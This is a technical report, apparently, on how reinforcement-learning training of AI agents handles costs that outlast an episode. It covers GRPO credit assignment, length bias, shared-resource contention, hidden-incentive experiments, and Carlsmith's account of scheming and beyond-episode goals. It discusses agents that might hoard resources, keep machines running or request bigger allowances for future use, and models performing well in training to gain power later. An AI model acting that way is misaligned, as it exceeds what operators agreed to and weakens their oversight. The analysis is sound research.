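# Cumulative Resource Use and Multi-Episode Objectives in Trained AI Agents

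## Episodes, rewards and costs that outlast a task

An AI agent's cumulative resource use is the total computing time, money and shared resources it consumes across its tasks. Developers usually train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score normally covers only one attempt, so an agent can score very well and still, over a month of work, consume far more than its operator would have agreed to.

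### Agents, episodes and the training cycle

An *agent* is a system that acts in an environment and observes the results. Most of the agents that raise this problem today are language models (neural networks that produce text) with tools that let them run commands, edit files, search the web or call services that charge by use. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it.

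An *episode* is one training attempt at a task, from its starting state to its end. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the agent and environment alternate until the agent signals completion or reaches a turn limit. A *reward* is a number that the training system assigns to what happened, and the *return* is the total reward in one episode. In that paper, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode, which is 1 if tests on the final state of the environment pass and 0 otherwise, so the reward and return are the same number. A program learning a video game may instead collect points at every step, and its return is their sum.

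Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how Amazon runs the cycle for agents that write software:

1. The trainer picks a task, which consists of a code repository at a fixed version, a description of a problem in it, and a set of tests. It starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment built from a stored image, and the agent runs commands and edits files there over many turns.
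2. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them in a second sandbox built from the same image, and runs the tests. The result is the reward. Changes that fail the tests score zero.
3. The trainer releases both sandboxes, and the next attempt starts again from the stored image.
4. The reward goes to the part of the system that updates the network. It uses group relative policy optimisation, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Choices made in attempts that beat the group's average become more probable, and choices made in the worse attempts become less so.

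In two weeks Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in this way, for 122 training runs.

The third step, the reset, keeps episodes separate. In the training system of *LEGO-RL* (2026), too, every trial runs in a fresh, isolated sandbox. If an agent deletes a file or breaks an installation, the damage does not carry over to the next attempt. Sandman can reuse a grading sandbox, but the ordinary commands for restoring a repository do not restore everything around it. The service therefore also checks installed packages, system directories and running processes, and deletes the sandbox if it cannot restore them.

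The trouble is justified because learning without resets is hard. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents in small worlds where a single episode went on indefinitely. In one world, the agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. Without resets, it rarely earned any reward and ended up stuck in the corners of the map.

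But a reset restores only what is inside the sandbox. It doesn't recover the computing time or the money spent on it, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't record either. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes were idle for 74 to 91% of their lifetimes while the model produced its next action, with processor and memory reserved throughout.

### Two objectives

Written out, the usual aim of training is to find the policy π that maximises

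J(π) = E[G],

where G is the return of one episode and E is an average over the training tasks and over the chance element in the agent's attempts. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) states the objective in this form for a language model that answers questions with the help of tools. Each question contributes the reward of its own attempt, and the formula has no term that links one attempt to another.

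Somebody who pays for K tasks out of one pot wants something else:

maximise E[V(1) + V(2) + … + V(K)], subject to C(1) + C(2) + … + C(K) ≤ B.

Here V(k) is the value of what the agent achieves on task k, C(k) is the amount of the resource it uses on that task, and B is the *shared budget*, a single limit across all K episodes. The problem is older than language-model agents. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) points to its classical form, "bandits with knapsacks", which dates from 2013. In that problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards and resource use it has to discover, and must stop when the resource runs out.

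Two similar objectives are easy to confuse with this one. Constrained Markov decision processes, a standard framework for learning under limits, typically bound the *expected* cumulative cost, as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes. A policy can meet such a bound on average and still exceed the limit in a particular month, which the inequality above forbids. The same paper trains agents to divide a budget among the turns of one episode. If every episode stays within its own limit b, the total over K episodes stays within K × b. This helps limit total use when K has a ceiling, but does little when anyone can start another task.

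The objectives can diverge widely. Suppose an agent has 100 similar bugs to fix and $100 to spend. A quick attempt costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while a thorough one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a fix, regardless of cost, the thorough attempt has the higher expected reward in every episode. But an agent that always chooses it runs out of money after 20 bugs and fixes about 18 of them, whereas quick attempts on all 100 would fix about 80.

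The two objectives favor the same behavior when the resource is effectively unlimited. With $500 available, for example, a thorough attempt on every bug is best under both. They also favor the same behavior when each episode's reward includes the correct charge for what the episode uses. That charge is the resource's *shadow price*, the value lost elsewhere when one more unit is used here. If the reward falls by 0.05 for every dollar spent, a quick attempt is worth 0.75 on average and a thorough one 0.65, so an agent concerned only with the current episode makes quick attempts, as the $100 budget requires. The objectives diverge when the resource is scarce and the charge is missing or wrong. Too high a charge also does harm. With $500 available, the same 0.05 charge would leave $400 unspent and ten more bugs unfixed. The objectives also diverge when one episode changes the conditions that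 later episodes start from, unless the charge covers that effect.

### Kinds of long-run cost

The inequality adds up costs, which is accurate for *metered* costs. These are uses that somebody can count as they happen, such as tokens, tool calls, hours on a graphics processor (GPU) or dollars. If prices stay constant, a dollar spent on the first task adds as much to the total as a dollar spent on the last.

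An exhaustible stock is a fixed supply that shrinks with use and is never replenished, such as a one-off grant of computing credit or the last few grams of a laboratory sample. With such a stock, the amount left matters as well as the amount used, and depletion can make later tasks both fewer and harder. Co-Reyes and colleagues built a small version of this into a hunting task, though their aim was to make learning without resets easier. Some of the deer walked towards the agent, and once it had eaten those, only deer that fled were left.

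Renewable stocks grow back, often at a rate that depends on how much is left. If S(k) is the stock before task k, C(k) is the amount the task uses and g is the regrowth, then S(k+1) = S(k) − C(k) + g(S(k)). The order and pace of use therefore matter as well as the total. In a fishery, the textbook case, a catch that does no lasting damage over ten years might destroy the stock if boats took it in one year.

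Lost options can also outlast a task, but nobody counts them. An agent might delete the only copy of a log that an investigator would have wanted next year, or commit its employer to one supplier and so rule out a better one. These losses have no C(k) to include in the sum. The closest concept in the formal literature is the irreversible state, from which the agent cannot return by its own actions. Co-Reyes and colleagues observe that an agent training without resets can become stuck in such a state until somebody helps it out. Training with resets removes the problem from the agent's experience, since the next episode starts as if the loss had never happened.

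One course of action can incur several of these costs at once. An agent that keeps sending patches to a volunteer who maintains free software uses tokens, which its operator measures, and the volunteer's reviewing hours, which renew each week. If the volunteer gives up and closes the project to outside contributions, everyone else loses the option to contribute, but the operator's accounts still show only the tokens.

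### Whose use goes into the total

A total also depends on whose consumption it includes. The narrowest scope is one instance, a running copy of an agent with its own task and history. A wider scope includes all copies of a model. They share one policy, so a wasteful habit in one copy is likely to appear in thousands, though each copy observes only its own small part of the consumption. The widest scope is an organisation, whose agents may run on models from several developers. Those models come from separate training processes, none of which took the organisation's total into account.

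Limits also differ in what spending they cover. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Lung (2026) reports in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* that spending on one tool does not count against the allowance for another. An employee using two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month without special permission, and Uber's potential spending grows with each tool it adopts.

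Amazon's training cluster has the same gap, but for a resource other than money. Every new sandbox passes through admission and network systems that many jobs share. One group of runs averaged 1.8 requests a second, but the load reached 132 requests in one second when two runs happened to start together. Sandman now paces requests within a job or a worker, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that no budget applies across separate jobs.

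### The bills of 2026

In 2026 these totals became a practical worry for companies. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reported that Uber had spent its full-year allocation for AI coding tools in that time. The monthly allowances began after that.

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 US businesses. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported monthly spending per employee of $7,449 for the heaviest-spending 1% of firms, $611 for the top 10% and $11.38 for the median firm, about the price of one seat on a chatbot subscription. For October, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), also from Ramp, reported $10,200, $801 and $16.32 for the same groups, and attributed 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to 1% of businesses.

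Most of the jump at the top comes from a change in how Ramp counts spending. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the company raised its estimates for the top 1% in all periods after adding vendors to its data. The July estimate was $7,400.50 in Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) and $9,873 after the revision, so on a consistent basis October was only about 3% higher than July. The figures also include chat subscriptions and rented GPUs, not just agents. They still show that the problem is concentrated at the top and that cumulative use is hardly a problem for the median firm.

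Such totals should not be taken as evidence of what reinforcement learning taught the agents, because people had their own reasons to increase spending. Before its budget ran out, Uber had ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI tools. The practice was common enough to be given a name, "tokenmaxxing", and the business newspaper Mint describes a display at Meta that gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". In the same article, Mint also attributes the spending to the technology, in particular to agents that build other agents.

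The two causes are hard to separate even in a single small case. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive, Branden Jenkins, whose weekend of coding cost $1,000. Jenkins attributed much of the waste to the agent's own mistakes. But he had also set the account to refill automatically, had no spending limit, and by his own description kept telling the agent "more of that" until the project had gone in a direction he did not want.

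Uber's later figures show the same pattern. Mills (2026) reported in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by August, weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, total spending had held steady since April, and the cost of a session was 52% below its June peak. Judged by session, costs had halved, even though the company's total spending had not changed. Uber credits its own measures: sending small tasks to cheaper models, limiting the length of sessions, storing repeated input for longer and showing engineers the running cost.

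If agents ran mostly unattended, their use would spread evenly over the week. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly its share of card transactions. This suggests that employees still start and supervise most sessions. The finding leaves open how many tokens an agent uses once an employee has started it, which is the part that training could influence. Measuring that influence would require data that monthly invoices don't contain, from giving the same tasks to agents trained on different rewards and comparing their token use.

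## Checking which costs the training update can see

Theory can answer part of this question before anyone runs such an experiment. Training changes an agent through an explicit formula, and the formula shows which consequences of an action can affect how likely the agent is to repeat it. In most current training, those consequences do not include the harm that one attempt does to later attempts.

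### Credit stops at the end of the episode

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in Amazon's training cycle, belongs to the family of *policy-gradient* methods. Write θ for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, τ(k) for the actions the agent took in episode k, and G(k) for the return of that episode. After the episode, the trainer moves the weights by an amount proportional to

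[G(k) − b(k)] × ∇ log π(τ(k)).

The last factor is the direction to move θ to make those actions more probable. The bracket is the *advantage*, which sets the size and sign of the move. The *baseline*, b(k), represents a typical return on that task (in GRPO, the group's average).

The baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) explains why. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the pushes towards each action, averaged over how often the agent takes it, cancel exactly. They still cancel when multiplied by the baseline, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

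The same cancellation settles what happens across episodes. Suppose that an operator cares about the total return of two episodes, and that what the agent does in episode 1 affects the conditions it meets in episode 2. The gradient of that total is

E[G(1) × ∇ log π(τ(1))] + E[G(2) × ∇ log π(τ(2))] + E[G(2) × ∇ log π(τ(1))].

Ordinary training computes each episode's own term and leaves out the last one, which would credit the actions of episode 1 with their effect on the return of episode 2. (A fourth product, of the first return and the second episode's actions, averages zero, because later actions cannot change an earlier return.)

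Suppose the agent can run an optional paid search in episode 1. The search raises its chance of success in that episode by 0.05, but uses up credit that would have raised its chance of success in episode 2 by 0.30. Over both episodes, the search reduces the expected number of successes by 0.25. The update for episode 1 includes only the 0.05 gain, so it makes the search more likely. The lower return in episode 2 affects only the updates for actions taken in that episode, all of which start with the same empty account.

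Within an episode, by contrast, delayed effects count because every action shares in the final return. The designer's choice of episode boundary can therefore reverse what the agent learns. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated grocery wholesaler in which a language model does the buying for 90 days. When they optimised a daily score for restocking single items, the daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell. The daily score left out the links between days created by delivery fees with minimum orders, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash.

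The start of the scored span matters as well as its end. Bansal and colleagues later trained a model on the profit of the whole quarter, but each training attempt began from a saved morning between day 60 and day 85. Attempts from the same morning shared the same history, so earlier profit cancelled out when they were compared, and the update applied only to decisions from that morning on. The trained buyer became much steadier about protecting its customers from shortages, reversing that policy 1.0 times a quarter instead of 5.8. But it also kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases. The researchers suspect that a stock limit in the buyer's instructions caused this. The late start has not been shown to be the cause, but they propose training from earlier mornings next.

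### Resets, parallel copies and shuffled tasks

The analysis so far assumes that episode 1 can affect episode 2. A complete reset between episodes prevents this, so the omitted term is zero.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for distinguishing the two situations. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance, and absent otherwise. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not learn the behaviour at above-chance rates even with ample capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would. After a perfect reset, the incentive to save for the next episode is absent. If the account balance survives the reset, the incentive is present but hidden under the policy-gradient update. Hidden incentives are the more fragile case because a change to the training method can reveal them even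 if the environment and reward stay the same.

Two other common practices in large-scale training support the same conclusion. Trainers usually run several attempts at a task at the same time from the same stored image, so no attempt in the group can use what another saved. They also shuffle tasks, so if something does carry over, such as the remaining credit with an outside service, the benefit goes to whichever task comes next, often after the weights have changed. This weakens any link between how an agent behaves and the conditions it finds, which matters because some learning methods, described below, can pick up such a link.

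However, parallel attempts may use the same network connection, rate limit or queue at the same time, and then they affect one another *within* the episode.

### A missing reason to save is not a reason to waste

Omitting a cost from the update doesn't reward the agent for incurring it. If two methods succeed equally often and one uses ten times as many tokens, an outcome reward favours neither. Krueger and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour differs from forbidding it, and that the behaviour may still occur incidentally. An agent trained without a token penalty might still use few tokens, because it learned to do so in earlier training or because short attempts on those tasks fail less often. But where using more tokens helps even a little, the update favours it, because the update includes the small gain and omits the cost.

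Results from large models look less neutral than this. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, tracked questions that the model already answered perfectly on its first attempt and found that its answers kept getting longer as training continued. The paper calls this "length inertia" and reports continuous growth wherever nothing explicitly controlled length. In another run, under a loose answer-format rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Much of the added text was junk after the end of the answer, and a stricter rule prevented this by making the response stop there.

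A reward that doesn't depend on length would let length drift in either direction, with some models becoming terser. It wouldn't explain steady growth on questions where there was nothing left to gain. *Ring-Zero* offers roughly this explanation: perhaps a habit that helped on hard questions carried over to easy ones. The update itself can also favour length by accident, through a known mechanism.

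### How averaging over tokens favours long failures

The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. If attempt i has advantage A(i) and length L(i), every token in it receives the weight A(i)/L(i). If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer and −0.00025 in a 4,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each step of the longer failure less, including the steps where the agent continued instead of stopping.

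For correct answers, the same division favours brevity, because a short success gets a stronger push per token than a long one. The bias lengthens failures and shortens successes, so it should raise consumption most on hard tasks, where failures are common.

Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of each attempt's own length. With a constant of 4,000, every token in either wrong answer receives −0.00025, so the long answer's total penalty is four times the short one's. The correction also removes the division by the standard deviation of returns in the group. That division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

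Liu and colleagues compared the original GRPO formula with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under the original formula, responses kept getting longer after reward gains had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, response length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, also divided by response length, although the published PPO formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues guess that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

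Long wrong answers do not by themselves show that the bias is present. Liu and colleagues also measured DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the base model from which it was trained. The base model's wrong answers averaged about 1,040 characters and its correct ones about 620. After reinforcement learning, the averages were about 8,200 and 5,000. All the answers became far longer, but wrong answers were roughly 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. This gap may exist only because hard questions require longer work and produce more errors. Comparing formulas with everything else fixed provides much better evidence of the bias than the gap does.

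Later comparisons support the mechanism and complicate it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that, on one small model, wrong answers were markedly longer than correct ones when training averaged within each response. The paper contrasts this with DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same divisor. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) examined division by the standard deviation on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. With this division, responses grew faster early in training. The researchers then trained one model only on the updates that discourage failed attempts, and another only on those that encourage successes. The discouraging updates alone reproduced the growth. The standard deviation is small when nearly every attempt fails, so dividing by it could magnify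 an advantage up to 20 times.

Developers still run into this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, a study of stated budgets, used Dr. GRPO for all its training, partly because the divisions it removes can make failed attempts grow longer. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a cost penalty need the same precaution, because otherwise their results will also include the effect of the bias.

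Dr. GRPO removes an unintended reduction in the penalty for long failures, but it does not penalize token use. A success that took 4,000 tokens still has the same return as one that took 1,000.

### When parallel attempts share a resource

The worst case so far has been an update that leaves out a cost. If the attempts in a group compete for something, the update can instead include the cost with the wrong sign. The calculation below is original to this report.

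Suppose N attempts run in parallel, with returns r(1) to r(N), and each attempt's advantage is its return minus the group mean. Suppose also that attempt i makes extra use of a shared resource, such as a rate-limited search service. This leaves its own return unchanged and lowers the return of each of the other N − 1 attempts by d.

1. The group mean falls by (N − 1)d/N.
2. The return of attempt i has not changed, so its advantage *rises* by (N − 1)d/N.
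3. Each of the others loses d in return and gains (N − 1)d/N from the lower mean, so its advantage falls by d/N.

With eight attempts and d = 0.04, the heavy user gains 0.035 in relative score, and each of the other seven loses 0.005. The update makes the extra use more likely, even though it didn't benefit the attempt.

The extra use may also change the attempt's own return by some amount b. Its advantage then changes by (N − 1)(b + d)/N, while the group's total return changes by b − (N − 1)d. Training can therefore reinforce an action that lowers the return of every attempt, including the one that took it. If b = −0.02 in the example, the heavy user's advantage still rises by 0.0175, while the group's total return falls by 0.30.

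This is consistent with the rule that a baseline drops out on average, because the rule requires a baseline that is independent of the action. The group mean is independent only if the attempts do not affect one another. Comparing each attempt with the mean of the *others*, a method known as leave-one-out, does not help, because it only changes the gain from (N − 1)d/N to d. Liu and colleagues show that the two kinds of score differ only by the factor N/(N − 1), and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail at random, relies on the same scaling.

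*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a wider class of problems, where an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group. A bonus for varied answers is one example. The paper proves that the true gradient of the group's mean reward gives each attempt's effect on the others' rewards a weight of +1. In the resource example, the ordinary group score gives that effect a weight of −1/N. In the paper's exact computations, GRPO's relative error is 39 to 86%, and averaging over more data does not reduce it.

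The correction it proposes, Team-GRPO, credits each response with N times the change it causes in the group's mean reward. This is easy to compute for a variety bonus, because a program can rescore the group with one answer removed. It is harder for a crowded search service, because learning how the other seven attempts would have done without the eighth requires running them again or estimating the delay each call caused. Giving each attempt its own quota may be easier.

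How much this matters depends on d. Contention must be strong enough to change whether other attempts in the same group succeed. If the harm falls on another task's group, it drops out of the update, as in the sequential case. The agent's use of the resource must also vary, or the update has no difference to reinforce. These conditions could plausibly hold with tight time limits on a busy cluster, but not plausibly in well-provisioned sandboxes.

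A related effect appeared in the wholesale simulation, even without a shared resource. Bansal and colleagues first scored four continuations of the same quarter by comparing their profits in dollars. A crash counted as a $65,000 loss, which lowered the comparison so much that the continuations that finished received large positive advantages, even when their profits were more than $3,000 below that of a reference run. Over four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69%, and long-winded outputs close to the time limit became more common. The researchers suggest the distorted comparison as a plausible cause. With a different recipe, based on a yes-or-no test against the reference profit, 94% finished, and the outputs that training encouraged were shorter than those it discouraged (4,868 tokens per call versus 7,065).

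### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

All these cases show that "episode" can mean two things. Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes them in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers chose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. If training ran from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode cannot have exceeded six months, since no update could have depended on anything later, and it may be far shorter.

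A designer chooses the intuitive episode but has to find out what the incentivized episode is. Carlsmith points out that training a language model to predict text incentivizes it to prepare for later tokens while processing the current one. Someone who called each token an episode would be wrong to conclude that the model never plans ahead.

Carlsmith tests the distinction with an agent that chooses each day between taking +1 for itself and giving +10 to the next day's agent. Each day counts as an episode. If training teaches the agent to give, then the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Carlsmith thinks plain policy gradients teach it to take, but expresses some doubt in a footnote. An agent that inherits 10 from yesterday does much better than it expected, so the update will strengthen whatever it did today, and this might favour policies that tend to start from good days.

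The cancellation described above resolves the doubt for plain policy gradients. The inherited 10 reinforces whichever action the agent chooses that day, giving or taking. Because today's action cannot change yesterday's gift, these effects cancel over many days and add only noise. The remaining difference of 1 favours taking.

In the discussion under Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a commenter named Ofer described a learning rule that works differently. At the end of each episode, the rule leaves the model alone if it succeeded and scrambles all its weights if it failed. The rule uses only the result of the current episode, but a model lasts many episodes only if it keeps succeeding, so the process favours models that set up their own future successes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that such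 a rule optimises total performance and ignores episode boundaries. Dai observed that gradient descent differs because the gradient for one episode leads away from weights that do worse in that episode for the sake of later ones.

*Outer loops* reintroduce selection by survival. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning by an ordinary method as they go. The developer then keeps the agent that did best in the last game. Any agent that had somehow sacrificed early games to do better in the last would have an edge. Carlsmith notes that, depending on the details, such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. A vaguer kind of selection occurs when researchers try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith considers this kind generally weak enough to ignore when judging how likely scheming is.

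A long-run effect can also enter the reward as a forecast. If a supervisor predicts the harm an action will do next month and lowers today's reward accordingly, the update reflects that harm before it occurs. Carlsmith deliberately excludes such predictions from the definition of the incentivized episode, so the episode stays short even though the agent learns to avoid a distant harm. A correct penalty for resource use works this way and depends on an accurate forecast. The agent's own goals are a separate matter, since it could come to care about longer periods than any that training rewarded.

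### The hidden-incentives experiments

Krueger and colleagues turned the question into an experiment, and their paper is the origin of the standard test. It uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
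|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that cooperates throughout averages 0 per step, and one that defects throughout averages −1/2. The researchers set the learner's discount factor to zero, so that its update used only the immediate reward. They wanted it to defect, because defection shows that the incentive to invest in the future has stayed hidden. Someone worried about total consumption may hope for the opposite result, but the measurement is the same.

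Under a simple policy-gradient method the agents defected, as the theory predicts. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many populations then cooperated most of the time, even though the rewards were the same and each learner still used only its immediate reward. This happened more often with shorter intervals between rounds of copying and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual cooperator for the copying to spread.

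One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer policy-gradient step on the summed reward of the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, where rewards are not summed over time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is benefiting from it, and selection picks up this correlation. The correlation cancels out in plain policy gradients but not in a comparison between different learners, because cooperators really are in better circumstances.

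A supervised version gave the same pattern. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and a bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with population-based training often exploited this effect, while those trained the ordinary way did not.

The most surprising result came from Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally chooses at random. Even with a discount factor of zero, three of five runs settled into cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The cause is again a correlation, here between consecutive actions. While the agent is mostly cooperating, cooperation earns about 0 because the previous step was usually cooperative too. If the estimate for defection overtakes the estimate for cooperation,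 the agent starts to defect repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, which soon lowers the estimate for defection again and keeps the two estimates close together.

The appendix qualifies this finding. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. All 10 started with an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection and from a state in which the agent had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. Cooperation sometimes lasted for 50,000 steps, but the researchers do not claim it would last forever.

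Theory supports that caution. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that methods of this type cannot converge to a policy unless it is *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. Constant cooperation is not ratifiable here, because an agent whose past self always cooperates earns 1/2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The runs therefore presumably stayed near constant cooperation without converging to it.

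### Context swapping and what followed

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner in that copy rather than for itself. Where an outer loop compares learners, cooperating even counts against the learner, because it raises a rival's score. The group-score calculation applies here too, with a benefit in place of a harm.

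In both the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. With Q-learning, swapping prevented majority cooperation in every run.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting. The researchers simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in that type of article, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its audience. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but also made the audience and its interests shift faster. It caused no extra shift among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, which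 suggests that only fairly capable learners exploited the opportunity to change their audience. Context swapping didn't noticeably slow the shift. Without population-based training, it mainly hindered learning, because the copies of the simulated audience had diverged and a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next.

That failure is relevant to shuffled training, which resembles unintentional context swapping. Shuffling should work best when tasks are interchangeable and each leaves its surroundings mostly unchanged. Long-lived deployments with their own files, customers or stocks are more like the recommender.

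There appears to be no published replication with language models, even though the experiments are small and cheap. The closest follow-up work is in economics, where researchers ask whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes two independent Q-learners whose estimates become linked and sustain cooperation, much like the locked estimates above. It shows that enough random exploration rules out a steady state in which both learn to cooperate. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024; latest version August 2026) proves that, in a class of pricing games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, such cooperation eventually breaks down if the programs keep exploring. This may take a very long time, and in the paper's simulations the time grew faster than exponentially as the programs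 gave more weight to the future. These games have two players and fixed learning rates, so the results don't transfer directly to an agent that plays against its own past.

The policy-gradient result applies to language-model agents by default, because GRPO and its variants are policy-gradient methods. The Q-learning result is mostly a warning that a discount factor of zero guarantees less than it seems to. Outer loops deserve more attention, since developers routinely choose among training runs and saved versions of a model. Some designs also link episodes on purpose. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a setup in which the environment resets but the agent keeps the transcript of its earlier attempts.

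### An audit of the training process

In the 2019 discussion, Christiano suggested asking of any training method whether a policy with a particular property would be more likely to come out of it. To apply this to cumulative use, take a specific habit, such as draining a shared account or leaving notes that save work later, and go through the training process in this order:

1. *What persists between episodes?* List everything that an attempt can change and the reset does not restore. Candidates include balances and rate limits at outside services, caches, memory files, messages to real people, and attempts that later serve as training data. Check the list by running the same task after a frugal attempt and after a wasteful one and comparing the returns. If they match, and the list is complete, there is no cross-episode incentive for the rest of the process to reveal.

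2. *What does anyone select on longer spans?* Look for population-based training, automatic tuning of settings, and the choice of one saved model or run over another. For each, write down the measure that decides the choice, how many episodes it covers and how often the choice takes place. A developer who picks the model with the lowest monthly bill is applying a long-run incentive, though a weak one if it happens once among five candidates. Copying every few steps among a thousand candidates is a different matter.

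3. *What does the trainer score relative to other attempts?* Find the baseline and establish whether the attempts behind it can slow, block or help one another. If they can, estimate d by running a group once with a deliberately heavy user in it and once without, then either separate the quotas or correct the score. Check at the same point whether the formula divides by each attempt's own length, and how low it scores a crash.

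## Predicting whether the trained agent looks past the episode

An agent can leave training with a goal that extends past the episode even if that audit finds nothing carried over between episodes and no outer loop. Training reinforces actions for their results within the incentivized episode, so all motives that lead to the same actions in that span receive the same reward. Similarly, an employer who pays by the day can't tell from a clerk's punctuality whether the clerk wants the day's wage, is punctual by habit, or is saving for a house.

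### Three outcomes and their bills

Suppose an agent was trained on separate research questions, each with a new allowance of paid searches and a reward for a correct answer. Its operator now gives it fifty questions a week and one prepaid search account for all of them.

The agent may be *indifferent* to later costs. In that case, it runs a search whenever doing so helps even slightly with the current question, and a low balance doesn't change its behavior until it interferes with answering that question. If the agent responds to what the current task rewards, a correct charge for each search would make it search less.

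The agent may carry over a *habit* of searching about as often as it learned to in training, whether or not the reason still applies. For example, it may stop early even when its account is unlimited and one more search would have caught an error, or keep searching after the fifth search returns the same page as the fourth.

The agent may instead have a *beyond-episode goal*, which concerns outcomes after or outside the current episode. It then gives up some accuracy on today's question if it expects the credit to be worth more on Thursday's, and how much it gives up depends on how valuable it expects the credit to be then. The agent might save credit, but it might also gather resources for later, which could raise the bill. For example, it might run searches that only future questions need, keep a rented machine switched on, or ask for a larger allowance.

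A single agent can combine these. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a trained network as containing many "cognitive patterns" that push for particular actions. A *motivation* is a pattern that pushes for whichever actions are expected to lead to some result, and an agent can have one without having a coherent long-term goal. An agent could therefore waste resources out of habit in most situations and have a weak motivation to save them in a few.

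### How unscored traits spread

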